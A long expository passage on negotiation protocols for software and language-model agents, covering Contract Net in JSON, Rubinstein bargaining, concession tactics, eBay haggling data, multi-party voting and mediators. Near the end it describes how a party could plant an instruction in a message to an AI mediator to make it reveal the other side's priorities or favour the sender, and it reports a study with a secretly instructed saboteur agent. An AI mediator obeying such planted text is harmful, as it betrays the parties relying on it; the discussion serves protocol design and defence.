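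The small set of verbs also did not suit real business well. In the 2013 paper, Singh gives the example of a price quote, which may report the last trade on a stock market but is a firm offer in a shop. Chopra and Singh observe that the standard meanings were rarely adequate, so developers added their own without documenting them. Two agents could then exchange valid FIPA messages and still disagree about whether they had a deal. These explanations come from researchers who wanted the field to succeed and had alternatives to promote, so they may give too much weight to semantics and too little to lack of demand.

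### The Contract Net in JSON

*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) revives the Contract Net as a message exchange for personal language-model agents. One agent sends a call for proposals with a deadline, others reply with offers, and the first agent accepts or rejects them. The messages are in JSON, the same text format as the bicycle offer. Each message has an envelope and a payload. The envelope contains an identifier, the sender and recipients, a time limit and a record of consent, and the payload must match a schema. Gateways check the sender's identity and the format before delivery, and limit how many messages an agent can send. Recipients acknowledge each message, and the sender resends any that are not acknowledged.

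LLM-X does not use FIPA's definitions of belief. Its schemas check the form of a message and leave its meaning to the application. Lorenzoni and colleagues say that schema validation reduces the risk of prompt injection, but it can do so only if the conditions field in offers and the constraints field in calls for proposals do not accept free text.

The exchange also has three policies for closing a round. Under High, the strictest, a round stays open until all the offers arrive. The paper gives conflicting definitions of the other two, Medium and Low. In the experiments, a Medium round could close at the first valid offer, and Low rounds ended without an explicit acceptance.

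Lorenzoni and colleagues tested the exchange with 5, 9 and 12 contractors, which were scripted Python programs rather than language models. In two-minute runs under the Low policy, the average delay rose from 1–3 milliseconds with 5 contractors to 5–7 milliseconds with 12. In a twelve-hour run with 12 contractors under the High policy, the delay averaged 6.18 milliseconds per round and did not increase over time. Language models usually take seconds to write a reply, so an exchange like this would add almost nothing to the time they take to negotiate.

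The other results are less clear. The twelve-hour run had 1,612 calls for proposals but only 806 valid rounds, with 12 offers in each. Half of the calls produced no valid round, although the paper reports 100% completion. A short run with 12 contractors shows the same pattern, with full and empty rounds alternating. The abstract says stricter policies increase delay, but in the two-hour runs High averaged 6.00 milliseconds per round and Medium 8.35. It also says they improve fairness, although the experiments measured only delays and message counts. The short High runs produced no acceptances or rejections, so they tested message delivery without completing a negotiation.

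LLM-X also has a schema for alternating offers, in which two agents exchange counter-proposals until they agree or give up. Each offer contains the proposed terms, how long it is valid and the conditions for accepting it. Lorenzoni and colleagues report no measurements of this schema. They call it a FIPA standard, but it is not on Poslad's list of FIPA protocols.

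## Alternating offers between two agents

Under the alternating-offers protocol, an agent that dislikes an offer can make a counteroffer. In the Contract Net, a bidder states its terms only once, and the manager accepts or rejects them. The agents in Project Deal's folding-bike sale wrote in free text, but their bargaining followed the alternating-offers pattern. One proposed 75, the other countered with 55, the first proposed 65, and the other accepted. Economists have studied the protocol since the 1980s, and millions of people have used a version of it on eBay.

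### Accept, counter or leave

The whole protocol fits into four steps:

1. The agents agree on the issues, the deadline and who goes first.
2. The first agent makes an offer.
3. The other agent accepts it, makes a counter-offer or leaves. If it accepts, they have a deal. If it leaves, they don't.
4. After a counter-offer, the agents swap roles and repeat step 3. If the deadline passes first, there is no deal.

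*Designing Responsive and Deliberative Automated Negotiators* (Faratin, Sierra and colleagues, 1999) represents these rules as a state machine with five states: the start, one for each agent's pending offer, agreement and withdrawal. The rules don't guarantee that the agents will ever leave the two offer states, so in practice deadlines end the talks. A validator can enforce the rules and deadlines using the turn numbers and expiry times in the bicycle schema.

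### What patience is worth

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) asked how two rational agents would divide a pie of size 1 if they could alternate offers indefinitely. Each round of delay multiplies the pie's value to an agent by that agent's *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, so both have a reason to agree early. With a factor of 0.9, the whole pie next round is worth the same as nine tenths of it now.

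Agent 1 proposes first. Let d₁ and d₂ be the discount factors of agents 1 and 2. Let x be the share agent 1 gets when it proposes, and y the share agent 2 gets when it proposes. Because there is no deadline, each agent faces the same situation every time it proposes, so suppose x and y are constant.

1. If agent 2 rejects an offer, it will get y in the next round, which is worth d₂y now. It will therefore accept d₂y but nothing less. Agent 1 offers exactly that and keeps x = 1 − d₂y.
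2. The same reasoning applies when agent 2 proposes, so y = 1 − d₁x.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − d₂(1 − d₁x), and therefore

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

This leaves open whether some other pair of strategies, with shares that change from round to round, could also be stable. A shorter proof than Rubinstein's rules that out, and Rasmusen (2001) credits it to the economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let M be the largest share that agent 1 could get as proposer under any stable pair of strategies. Agent 1 never has reason to hold out for more than d₁M, so agent 2 can always secure at least 1 − d₁M on its own turn. Agent 1 must then leave agent 2 at least d₂(1 − d₁M), so M can't exceed the formula above. The same argument applied to agent 1's smallest possible share shows that it can't fall below the formula. The largest and smallest shares are therefore equal,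 and only one division is possible.

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or 0.526, of the surplus. In the bicycle sale, with $40 to divide, a seller that went first would ask for $81.05 and the buyer would accept at once. If the buyer were less patient, with a factor of 0.8, the seller's share would be 0.2/0.28, or 0.714, and the price would be $88.57. Patience matters more here than going first, since the seller would still get 0.643 if the impatient buyer made the first offer.

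Software agents can exchange offers very quickly, which makes patience matter more relative to going first. Suppose 0.9 and 0.8 are discount factors per day, and the agents get through a hundred rounds a day. When the agents are equally patient, the first proposer's share then falls from 0.526 to 0.500, so going first gives almost no advantage. But the patient seller's share falls only from 0.714 to 0.680.

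The result depends on several assumptions, including how delay reduces an agent's payoff, and small changes to them can have large effects. Rubinstein also considered agents that lose a fixed amount per round, as an agent might if its owner paid for every call to a language model. If the first proposer loses less per round than the other agent, even by a cent, it gets the entire surplus.

Another assumption is that the talks have no deadline. Suppose that both discount factors are 0.9 and the protocol allows ten offers. Agent 2 makes the tenth, and agent 1 must accept whatever it is offered. Working backwards shows that agent 1 gets only 34% of the surplus in the first round. With a limit of nine offers, agent 1 makes the last one and gets 73%. Whoever sets the limit can therefore favour one side without changing any other rule.

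The model also assumes that nothing else happens while the agents disagree. But a supplier and a customer renegotiating a contract may keep trading under the old one, and each can make that trading better or worse for the other. Busch and Wen (1995) show in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* that when the agents' gains during a disagreement depend on such choices, the model can have several stable outcomes, so the theory no longer predicts a single price.

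The most demanding assumption in Rubinstein's model is that each agent knows the other's limit and patience. Language models have followed the model's pattern when given each other's limits. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) restricted Gemini agents to short fixed moves and found that the seller's share stayed roughly constant as its costs changed. But principals normally keep their limits private, and then even rational agents may delay agreement.

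Suppose the bicycle seller, whose minimum is $60, thinks that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $100 or $85. To keep the sums short, let only the seller name prices, once today and once tomorrow, with discount factors of 0.95 for the seller and 0.8 for the buyer. If the seller asks for $85 today, either kind of buyer accepts, and the seller gains $25. It can do slightly better by asking for $88 today and $85 tomorrow. A buyer with a $100 limit gains $12 by accepting today, and waiting for a $15 gain tomorrow is also worth 0.8 × 15 = $12, so it may as well accept. A buyer with an $85 limit has to wait. The seller's average gain is then

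½ × 28 + ½ × 0.95 × 25 = $25.88.

So half the time, a sale that both sides could have made today is delayed until tomorrow. The delay is hard to avoid because any buyer would claim an $85 limit if the claim alone lowered the price. Waiting is better evidence of a low limit, since a buyer with more to gain from the sale loses more by waiting. If the talks might also break off overnight, some of these sales would never happen.

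### Who should concede next

The alternating-offers protocol lets a seller ask for $80 and then, a round later, for $90. The monotonic concession protocol forbids this. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's (1996) version, both agents make an offer simultaneously in each round, and each must either repeat its last offer or demand less. If one agent offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for, they have a deal. If both do, a coin toss decides which offer to adopt. If neither agent concedes in a round, the talks end without a deal.

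These rules guarantee that the bargaining ends, because a finite list of prices allows a limited number of concessions. If price is the only issue, a validator could enforce the rules by rejecting any offer that raises the seller's price or lowers the buyer's. Enforcement is harder when the agents also negotiate a second issue, such as delivery. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, defines a concession as a new offer that the counterpart prefers to the previous one. If the seller cuts its price by $10 but withdraws delivery, the validator needs the value of delivery to the buyer to determine whether the new offer is a concession.

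The rules don't determine which agent should give way. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that it should be the one less willing to risk a breakdown, and measured that willingness as

Z = (gain from own offer − gain from counterpart's offer) / gain from own offer.

Suppose the seller is asking for $95 and the buyer is offering $70. Their limits are still $60 and $100.

| Offer | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
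|---|---|---|
| Seller's, at $95 | $35 | $5 |
| Buyer's, at $70 | $10 | $30 |

The seller's value is (35 − 10)/35 = 0.71 and the buyer's is (30 − 5)/30 = 0.83, so the seller concedes. It has more to lose from a breakdown because it would forgo the $10 gain on offer, while the buyer would forgo only $5. The economist John Harsanyi interpreted each value as the highest risk of breakdown that an agent would accept in order to stand firm. If the seller holds out for its $35 and the buyer refuses with probability p, the seller's expected gain is (1 − p) × $35, which exceeds a certain $10 only if p is below 0.71.

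Zeuthen's rule also requires the conceding agent to move far enough that its counterpart must concede next. If the seller offered $90, the two values would be equal and both agents would have to concede. At $89 the seller's value is 0.66 and the buyer's is 0.63, so the buyer concedes next. If the agents continue in whole dollars, they meet at $80. That price gives the largest possible product of the two gains, 20 × 20 = 400. The rule always leads towards such a deal because the agent whose offer has the smaller product concedes.

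The rule can fail at the last step. Suppose prices move in steps of $2, and the agents have reached $81 and $79. Their values are equal, so both should concede. But a seller that expects the buyer to concede does better by staying at $81. If the buyer reasons the same way, neither moves, and they lose a $40 surplus over a $2 difference. Endriss notes that agents can remove the temptation by choosing at random whether to concede, but then sometimes neither does. A simpler protocol avoids the problem by taking one offer from each agent and adopting the one with the larger product, so both may as well propose $80 immediately.

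In either case, somebody has to know both agents' gains, and neither bicycle agent does. If they declared their limits, either could gain by lying, as with the sealed numbers and the midpoint price.

### Conceding early or late

An agent can avoid this problem by basing its concessions on elapsed time, so that it needs only its own limit and a deadline. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings set out the standard formulas in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998). They had been building agents for British Telecom, where the sales, design, legal and surveying departments had to arrange services from each other before the company could quote a customer a price.

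Let T be the deadline and t the current round. The agent first calculates how far it should have moved towards its limit:

α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)(t/T)^(1/β).

Here κ is the fraction of its acceptable range that an agent concedes in its opening offer. A buyer offers min + α(t)(max − min), where min and max are the ends of its range. A seller asks for min + (1 − α(t))(max − min). Since α reaches 1 at the deadline, both finish at their reservation values.

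The number β determines when the agent concedes. If β is below 1, the agent holds its price until time has almost run out, which Faratin and colleagues call a Boulware tactic. If β is above 1, the agent is a conceder and moves towards its limit early. The exponent here is 1/β. Using β as the exponent would swap the two meanings, so a reported value of β can't be interpreted without its formula.

Take a bicycle seller with a range from $60 to $100, a κ of 0.1 and a deadline at round 10. With β = 5 it concedes early, and with β = 0.2 it concedes late:

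| Round | Early seller asks | Late seller asks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $96.00 | $96.00 |
| 1 | $73.29 | $96.00 |
| 3 | $67.70 | $95.91 |
| 6 | $63.50 | $93.20 |
| 7 | $62.48 | $89.95 |
| 9 | $60.75 | $74.74 |
| 10 | $60.00 | $60.00 |

Faratin and colleagues also give an exponential formula, under which an agent with a small β waits even longer to concede. With the same settings, the late seller would still be asking for $90.64 in round 9.

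An agent following one of these paths accepts any offer better than the counter-offer it is about to make. Suppose a buyer starts at $55 and raises its offer by $4.50 each round, up to its limit of $100. In round 3 the buyer offers $68.50, and the early seller accepts because it was about to ask for $67.70. The late seller keeps bargaining until round 7, when it asks for $89.95 and the buyer accepts because it was about to offer $91. Waiting four more rounds raises the seller's gain from $8.50 to $29.95, which would be worthwhile even if each round of delay reduced that gain by 10%.

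The late path is riskier. If a buyer with a $90 limit had to leave after round 6, the late seller would still be asking for $93.20, and the two agents would lose a $30 surplus. If the agents can send only offers, the buyer can't tell the seller that it is about to leave.

An agent can base its offers on more than time. Faratin and colleagues describe tactics that concede faster as a resource runs out, and others that imitate the counterpart, for example by conceding the same percentage the counterpart last conceded. An agent can also combine tactics by taking a weighted average. If a time-based tactic gives a price of $84 and an imitative one gives $80, an agent that weights the time-based tactic three times as heavily asks for $83. The agent can change these weights during the negotiation.

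A fixed path is easy to exploit once the counterpart recognises it. A buyer that knew either column of the table could refuse everything until round 10 and then pay $60. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained neural networks against agents with time-based paths, and the networks learned to exploit them. A seller can protect itself by keeping its deadline secret, or by no longer lowering its price before it reaches its minimum. Neither works perfectly, and a secret deadline makes the two sides more likely to run out of time.

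The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest that began in 2010, has tested many such strategies against each other. In its early two-party rounds, agents alternated offers on several issues, against a deadline and without knowing each other's preferences. The 2011 winner, HardHeaded, conceded very little until late in the talks. Tim Baarslag and his co-authors concluded from that year's results that the agents that adapted most to their opponents were robust but didn't necessarily win. Bergemann and colleagues found a similar advantage among language models, where the most successful player opened far from its limit and then conceded in measured steps. These results depend on which agents compete, because a stubborn agent does well only when enough of its opponents concede.

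### Twenty-five million negotiations on eBay

The best evidence on how people use the protocol comes from eBay's Best Offer, introduced in 2005. A seller lists an item at a fixed price and invites offers. The seller can accept an offer, decline it or make a counter-offer, and the buyer can respond in the same way. After a refusal, the buyer can make another offer, and can always pay the listed price. Each offer expires after 48 hours. Each side could make three offers until 2017, when eBay raised the limit to five. A seller can also set hidden thresholds at which the site accepts or declines offers automatically, which amounts to a very simple negotiating agent.

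*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 25 million of these negotiations from 2012 and 2013. The average first offer was 61% of the listed price. Sellers accepted 33% of first offers, countered 27% and declined the other 40%. After a refusal, 37% of buyers made another offer. Overall, 45% of the negotiations led to a deal, at an average of 73% of the listed price. Negotiations averaged 1.7 offers, and only about 1% reached the limit on offers.

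Some of this fits the theory. Rubinstein's agents settle immediately, and about a third of the real negotiations also ended that way. Patient buyers seemed to do better, since those who chose slower shipping tended to get lower prices. Shipping choice is an indirect measure of patience, but it is hard to think of a better one in sales records. People haggled less over cheap items than expensive ones, as one would expect if each offer takes a fixed amount of effort.

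The later published version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* reports that existing models can't explain the way people reward concessions with concessions, or long negotiations that fail. When negotiations ended with the seller accepting the buyer's second offer, sellers had come down by an average of $13.37 per offer. When they ended with the seller declining that offer, the average was only $5.64, although the buyers had moved further.

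People also like to split the difference. If a seller lists an item at $100 and a buyer offers $60, a counter-offer of $80 is especially common. Backus and colleagues found that such halfway offers were more likely to succeed than some offers that gave the other side more money. Rubinstein's agents would never turn down a better price. A software agent could exploit this habit by making an extreme first offer to shift the midpoint.

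A failed negotiation is inefficient only if the buyer valued the item more than the seller did, and sales records don't show what it was worth to either of them. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen used people's offers and acceptances to estimate bounds on these values. For the median product, they found that 43% of negotiations failed even when the buyer valued the item more. The share of surplus lost isn't necessarily 43%, because either side could trade with someone else. But alternating offers still leave many worthwhile deals undone when people don't reveal what the item is worth to them.

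Free text may reduce these failures. *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) studies a change on eBay's German site, which in May 2016 began to let people attach messages to their offers on the desktop site but not in the mobile app. With the mobile app as a natural comparison group, the researchers found that breakdowns became less common. They also examined what sellers learned to write, and the results fit earlier research in which explaining costs helped while gushing could backfire. A schema with coded reasons could include costs, but it would lose the details that made a particular explanation convincing.

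On eBay, sellers' response times also reveal information that a price field doesn't contain. ChannelX (2025) reports on a study led by Miruna Cotet, which found that sellers took longer to reject good offers than bad ones. Sellers who took longer to reject a first offer were more likely to accept the buyer's second. Software agents can easily hide this information by sending every answer after the same delay, and a protocol could require them to.

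In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2023), Etan Green and Barry Plunkett used the same eBay records to train software agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to repeat the ones that bring higher rewards. These agents need millions of attempts, far more than they could make on the real site, so Green and Plunkett first trained a neural network to imitate eBay's users and then had the agents bargain with it.

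In Green and Plunkett's *The Science of the Deal* (2022), the trained agent started lower as a buyer than people do and bargained for longer, and it bought more items and paid less for them. As a seller, it rejected most first offers, especially the generous ones. A buyer who offers $90 for an item listed at $100 probably wants it badly enough to pay $100. The agent's refusal suggested that the listed price was firm, and the simulated buyers often went on to pay it in full. Green and Plunkett got most of the gains from simple rules based on what the agents had learned, so people could use the same tactics.

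These tactics need no words, only well-chosen offers and refusals. How well they would work on real people depends on how closely the imitation matches them. For example, the records include whether a buyer or seller attached a message, but not its text, so the imitation can't learn how people respond to different messages. The simulated buyers also can't learn from being exploited. If many real sellers began to reject generous first offers, buyers would have good reason to stop making them.

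## Negotiation among several parties and through a mediator

When two agents alternate offers, a rejection passes the turn to the other agent. With three or more, the protocol has to specify whose turn comes next and how many agents must accept before a deal binds them all. In some protocols, the proposals come from a mediator, a separate program with no stake in the deal, and the parties only vote on them.

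### Three agents take turns

Suppose a courier joins the bicycle sale. The seller's minimum is still $60, and the buyer would pay up to $115 for the bike, including delivery. Delivery costs the courier $10. The surplus is $115 − $60 − $10 = $45, and the agents must agree on what the buyer pays and how the seller and the courier divide it.

Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues (2017), in *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, extended alternating offers to cases like this with the stacked alternating offers protocol. The agents take turns in a fixed order. On its turn, an agent can accept the latest offer, replace it with a new one, or walk away, which ends the talks for everyone. An offer becomes a deal once all the other agents have accepted it in a row. If the order is seller, buyer, courier, the talks might go like this:

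1. The seller proposes that the buyer pay $105, with $85 for the seller and $20 for the courier.
2. The buyer replaces this with an offer to pay $90, with $72 for the seller and $18 for the courier.
3. The courier accepts, for a gain of $8.
4. The seller accepts, for a gain of $12, and they have a deal. The buyer gains $25.

The courier would have gained $10 under the seller's offer, but the buyer replaced that offer before the courier could vote on it. An agent's place in the order can therefore matter. Aydoğan and colleagues left the size of this effect to later research.

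They also designed a variant, the alternating multiple offers protocol, in which all the agents make offers each round and then vote on every offer, one at a time. The rounds continue until one offer has everyone's support. Here the courier would accept the seller's offer and the buyer would reject it, so the seller would learn that only the buyer objected. Agents can't walk away from the negotiation under this variant.

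Aydoğan and colleagues compared the protocols in ten three-party scenarios. The agents had three minutes for each negotiation and lowered their demands as time passed. The sum of the three agents' scores, each at most 1, was higher under the stacked protocol in all ten scenarios. In the scenario with the widest gap, the sum was 2.36 under the stacked protocol and 2.01 under the variant.

This is weak evidence against voting on every offer, because the extra votes used up time. The agents completed about 15,000 rounds under the stacked protocol and only 3,000 under the variant, so limiting rounds instead of time would have been a fairer test. Time may not explain everything, though, because agents using the variant still made about 9,000 offers, and the largest scenario had only 2,304 possible deals. Voting also adds many more messages as the number of agents grows. With three agents, a full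 round takes 3 messages under the stacked protocol and 12 under the variant, and with five agents it takes 5 and 30.

### Does everyone have to agree?

Both protocols require unanimity, so an agent that votes sensibly can't end up worse off than with no deal. But unanimity gives every agent a veto. The buyer and seller could make $40 without any delivery, so the courier adds only $5 to the surplus. Yet if all three must agree or get nothing, the courier can block the whole $45.

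If two votes out of three were enough, the buyer and the courier could agree that the buyer pays $60, the courier gets $15, and the seller hands over the bike for $45, which is $15 below the seller's minimum. Majority voting is individually rational only if the outvoted party can still refuse to take part.

Unanimous agreement gets harder to reach as the group grows. If every other agent has an independent 50% chance of accepting, an offer passes half the time between two agents but 1 time in 16 among five. Allowing one agent to dissent raises the chance among five to 5 in 16.

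Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, gave five language-model agents this four-out-of-five rule. The agents took turns proposing a complete deal on five issues, and the others voted on it. One agent had secret orders to prevent any agreement. Some deal always met the minimums of the other four, but with the saboteur opposed, all four had to support a deal for it to pass.

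In the main version, Gemini 2.5 Flash groups reached a deal in 47.0% of games, and Grok 4.1 Fast groups in 41.5%. Honest agents caused many of the failures to reach a deal. The two instructed to bargain hard rejected 72% of the proposals that met their own minimum with Gemini and 81% with Grok. GPT-5.4-Mini groups reached a deal in 95.5% of games. With reasoning turned off, they did so in 99.5%, but most of those deals gave some agent less than its minimum.

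Sarker and colleagues also had agents score how much they trusted each other and carry the scores into the next game. By the fifth game, more than 80% of these assessments identified the saboteur. The scores alone did not significantly change how often the agents agreed. When the researchers also explained to the agents how to use the scores in proposals and votes, Grok's agreement rate was up to 23 percentage points higher than in groups without scores.

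### From Camp David to an algorithm

Diplomats also use single-text negotiation to handle a long list of disputed terms. A mediator listens to the parties, writes one draft, and asks each side to criticise it. The mediator revises it until it seems as good as it will get, and only then asks each side to accept or reject it. At Camp David in 1978, US President Jimmy Carter and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance took drafts back and forth between Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel. Both leaders accepted after 23 drafts and 13 days. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher’s Single Negotiating Text*, credits the method to Fisher, a negotiation scholar, while other accounts credit the lawyer Louis Sohn.

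In *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003), Klein, Faratin and colleagues turned the method into an algorithm. Each contract could include or omit any of 100 clauses, giving 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible contracts. The mediator starts with a random contract, adds or removes one clause at random, and asks two agents to vote on the result. If both accept, the changed contract becomes the new draft. Otherwise the mediator returns to the last accepted draft and tries another change. Each negotiation ran for about 2,500 proposals.

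The clauses are interdependent, so the value of one depends on which others are in the contract. An agent's value for a contract is

U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ,

where Sᵢ is 1 if clause i is in the contract and 0 if it isn't. Hᵢᵢ is the value of clause i on its own, and Hᵢⱼ + Hⱼᵢ is what clauses i and j add when both are present. Klein and colleagues drew every H at random between −1 and 1, separately for each agent.

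Suppose a bicycle contract can include an electric motor and a battery. To the buyer, the motor alone is worth −0.3 because it adds weight and cost, and the battery alone is worth −0.2. Having both adds a further 0.9, so together they are worth 0.4. The mediator changes only one clause at a time, so a buyer's agent that accepts only improvements will reject each part and never reach the contract with both.

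In *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003), agents that accepted only improvements reached 98% of the best possible total value when the contract's clauses were independent, but 87% when they were interdependent.

### Why stubborn agents win

Klein and colleagues call agents that accept only improvements hill-climbers. They compared them with annealers, which sometimes accept a loss. An annealer accepts a change with probability

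P = min(1, e^(−loss/T)),

where the "temperature" T falls during the negotiation. At a temperature of 1, an annealer has a 74% chance of accepting the motor and its loss of 0.3, and may then discover that the battery makes up for it. At a temperature of 0.1, the chance is only 5%.

The table compares the total with the best possible total, and each agent's result with the best that agent could have had.

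| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climber | Hill-climber | 86% | 73% | 74% |
| Hill-climber | Annealer | 86% | 99% | 51% |
| Annealer | Annealer | 98% | 84% | 84% |

Two annealers do well together, but a hill-climber exploits an annealer, because the annealer accepts almost anything early on and the draft drifts towards what the hill-climber likes. An agent does better as a hill-climber against either kind of counterpart, getting 73% instead of 51% against a hill-climber and 99% instead of 84% against an annealer. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents that both choose hill-climbing get about 73% each when they could have had 84% as annealers.

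Klein and colleagues first tried starting the annealer at a lower temperature. The hill-climber could no longer exploit it, but the total was only slightly better than with two hill-climbers. They also tried an annealer that turned into a hill-climber once it recognised that it was facing one. It needed several hundred proposals to recognise this, but 40% to 60% of the final value was settled within the first 100.

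They made the mediator flexible instead. The agents can stay stubborn, but the mediator sometimes continues from a draft they have rejected, though less often as the negotiation goes on. A plain yes or no didn't give the mediator enough information, so each agent also marks its vote as strong or weak. A strong accept counts as 1, a weak accept as 0, a weak reject as −1 and a strong reject as −2. The mediator adds the two votes and keeps the draft if the sum is zero or more, so one agent's strong accept can override the other's weak reject. With honest votes, this gave 99% of the best possible total.

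An agent can cheat by marking all its votes as strong. A limit on overrides worked against this by keeping either agent from getting more than three overrides ahead of the other. Limiting the number of strong votes doesn't work, because an agent can save them for the end. The table shows what an agent gets with and without the limit on overrides.

| Agent's votes | Against an honest counterpart | Against an exaggerating counterpart |
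|---|---|---|
| Honest, no limit | 84% | 66% |
| Exaggerated, no limit | 93% | 81% |
| Honest, with limit | 84% | 81% |
| Exaggerated, with limit | 78% | 79% |

Without the limit on overrides, an agent always does better by exaggerating. The limit makes honesty the better strategy against both honest and exaggerating counterparts, because an exaggerator uses up its overrides on changes that bring it little, while an honest agent mostly uses them on changes it values highly.

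The result also held for agents that exaggerated at random or only near the end. Klein and colleagues did not prove that every other kind of lie would fail. Their random clauses interacted only in pairs, so good contracts may have been easier to find than they would be in practice. The experiments stopped after a fixed number of proposals without checking the result against any reservation value. In commercial use, each party would still need the chance to accept or reject the final contract, as at Camp David.

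### Trusting the mediator

An agent using this kind of mediator sees only lists of clauses and never reads anything its counterpart wrote, so it has the same protection that an offers-only schema would provide.

But both agents have to trust the mediator. It decides which changes to propose, and its rules allow it to ignore votes. A mediator that ignored one side's votes slightly more often would be hard to catch, because it is supposed to ignore some of them at random. The limit on overrides reduces the harm this could do. The mediator also learns a lot about both sides. Each vote carries two bits, so an agent reveals up to 5,000 bits over 2,500 proposals, about twelve times as much as a short paragraph of English. A dishonest mediator could tell one side what it had learned about the other's priorities.

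Some mechanisms require participants to disclose even more. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) contrasts mediation with combinatorial auctions, in which participants bid on bundles of items. According to the paper, such an auction collects everyone's full valuations at the start, while a mediator asks for preferences a few at a time and can stop once it finds a good outcome.

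Klein and colleagues also developed a version without the mediator. The agents take turns proposing a change to one clause, and a dice roll that both can see determines whether a rejected change is kept. An agent that overrides its counterpart gives it a token, and each agent starts with two. This version also averaged 99% of the best possible total, and it took only about 200 exchanges because the agents could propose changes they wanted. But each agent now sees its counterpart's votes, which only a mediator would otherwise have seen.

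A language model could save a mediator many of those 2,500 proposals by drafting sensible contracts instead of changing clauses at random, but it needs to know what the parties want. *Who Should Know What?* compared direct negotiation with mediation in 30 simulated markets. In the mediated version, a third copy of the model proposed a trade meant to maximise the two agents' total gain, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it. The mediator came close to that maximum when it had complete information about the agents' values. When it had little or only coarse information, the agents did better by negotiating directly, because they could learn from each other over as many as eight turns. However, a leak would do the most damage when the mediator had complete information.

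Parties may also lie to a mediator. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) reports simulations in which groups agreed in fewer rounds when language models drafted compromise texts, but the simulations did not include agents that misreport their preferences.

The evidence from human participants is mixed. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller in a heated dispute over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o as the buyer. The talks failed in 47.3% of cases with a GPT-5 mediator, 58.0% with an untrained human mediator and 54.2% with none, but these differences were not statistically significant. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, and the human mediators at 7%. When the two sides had different priorities, the AI's suggestions may have helped them reach better deals,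 but the difference from human mediators narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Professional mediators might have done better than untrained ones.

Hale and Gratch gave the mediator both sides' preferences and let it read every message the two sides wrote. In a commercial negotiation, this would bring back the problem that structured offers remove, because a party could plant an instruction in a message, for example telling the mediator to reveal the other side's priorities or to favour the party that wrote it. Even an honest suggestion from the mediator can leak information. If it proposes that the seller give a refund in return for a better review, the buyer gets a clue about how much the seller cares about the review.

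*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a second model that checks each of the mediator's messages before a user sees it, and rejects any that are longer than three sentences or ask more than one question. This may improve the messages, but whoever runs the mediator also runs the checker, so the parties still have to trust the same operator. Letting the parties send only votes would protect the mediator better, but the mediator would need many more proposals to learn what they want.

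## Posted prices and take-it-or-leave-it offers

In the most restrictive protocol, someone names one price for the item, each agent answers yes or no, and the negotiation ends. If every agent says yes, the sale goes ahead at that price. Shops have sold at posted prices since the nineteenth century, and most of the new technical standards for AI shopping agents also assume them.

### Who names the price

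Suppose the marketplace sets a price of $80 before it hears from either side. Neither agent can gain by answering dishonestly, whatever the other does, as with the outsider's price in the first bicycle example. This strong form of incentive compatibility is called *strategy-proofness*. Either agent can also refuse a price that would leave it worse off, so the protocol is individually rational.

All of this depends on setting the price without using either party's reports. If the marketplace asked for the buyer's budget and charged 80% of it, the buyer's agent would have a reason to understate the budget.

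When the seller names the price, the buyer's agent still has an easy decision, but the seller has the bargaining power. A seller that knew the buyer's limit was $100 would ask for $99.99 and keep almost all of the $40 surplus. Rubinstein's formula gives the same result for a buyer with a discount factor of zero, because such a buyer gains nothing by holding out for a later deal.

Usually the seller doesn't know the limit. Suppose it considers every limit from $0 to $100 equally likely, and its own minimum is c. A buyer accepts price p with probability (100 − p)/100, so the seller's expected gain is

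(p − c)(100 − p)/100.

A seller with minimum c maximizes its expected profit by asking for (100 + c)/2, halfway between its minimum and the highest possible buyer limit. A seller with a $60 minimum asks for $80. It gives up sales to buyers with limits between $60 and $80 because a lower price would earn it less from buyers with higher limits. If the buyer names the price and is equally uncertain about the seller's minimum, it offers half its own limit. A buyer with a $100 limit would offer this seller $50, the seller would refuse, and they would lose the entire $40 gain from trading.

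The advantage of naming the price also depends on the offer being final. If a seller lowers its price from $80 to $70 after a refusal, patient buyers have a reason to refuse the first offer. A validator can make the offer final by closing the negotiation after one answer, which strengthens whichever agent the protocol allows to make the offer.

### Why every protocol loses some good trades

A fixed price and a seller's offer both miss some sales that would have benefited both sides. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that other protocols can't avoid this either. Let v be the buyer's limit and c the seller's minimum. Suppose that they are independent, that each can fall anywhere in some range, and that the two ranges overlap. Then no protocol can meet all four of these conditions:

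- The parties trade whenever v is greater than c, and never when it is smaller.
- Each agent's best choice is to report honestly if it expects the other to be honest.
- Each agent expects to do at least as well as with no deal.
- Nobody else contributes money.

The second condition also covers alternating offers, even though nobody reports a limit in them. For any protocol, a machine could ask both agents for their limits, play the strategies that rational agents would settle on, and announce the result. An agent would have a reason to lie to the machine only if it also had a reason to play differently in the original negotiation, and rational agents would already have settled on strategies that leave no such reason. So haggling can't achieve anything that honest reporting can't. Economists call this the revelation principle.

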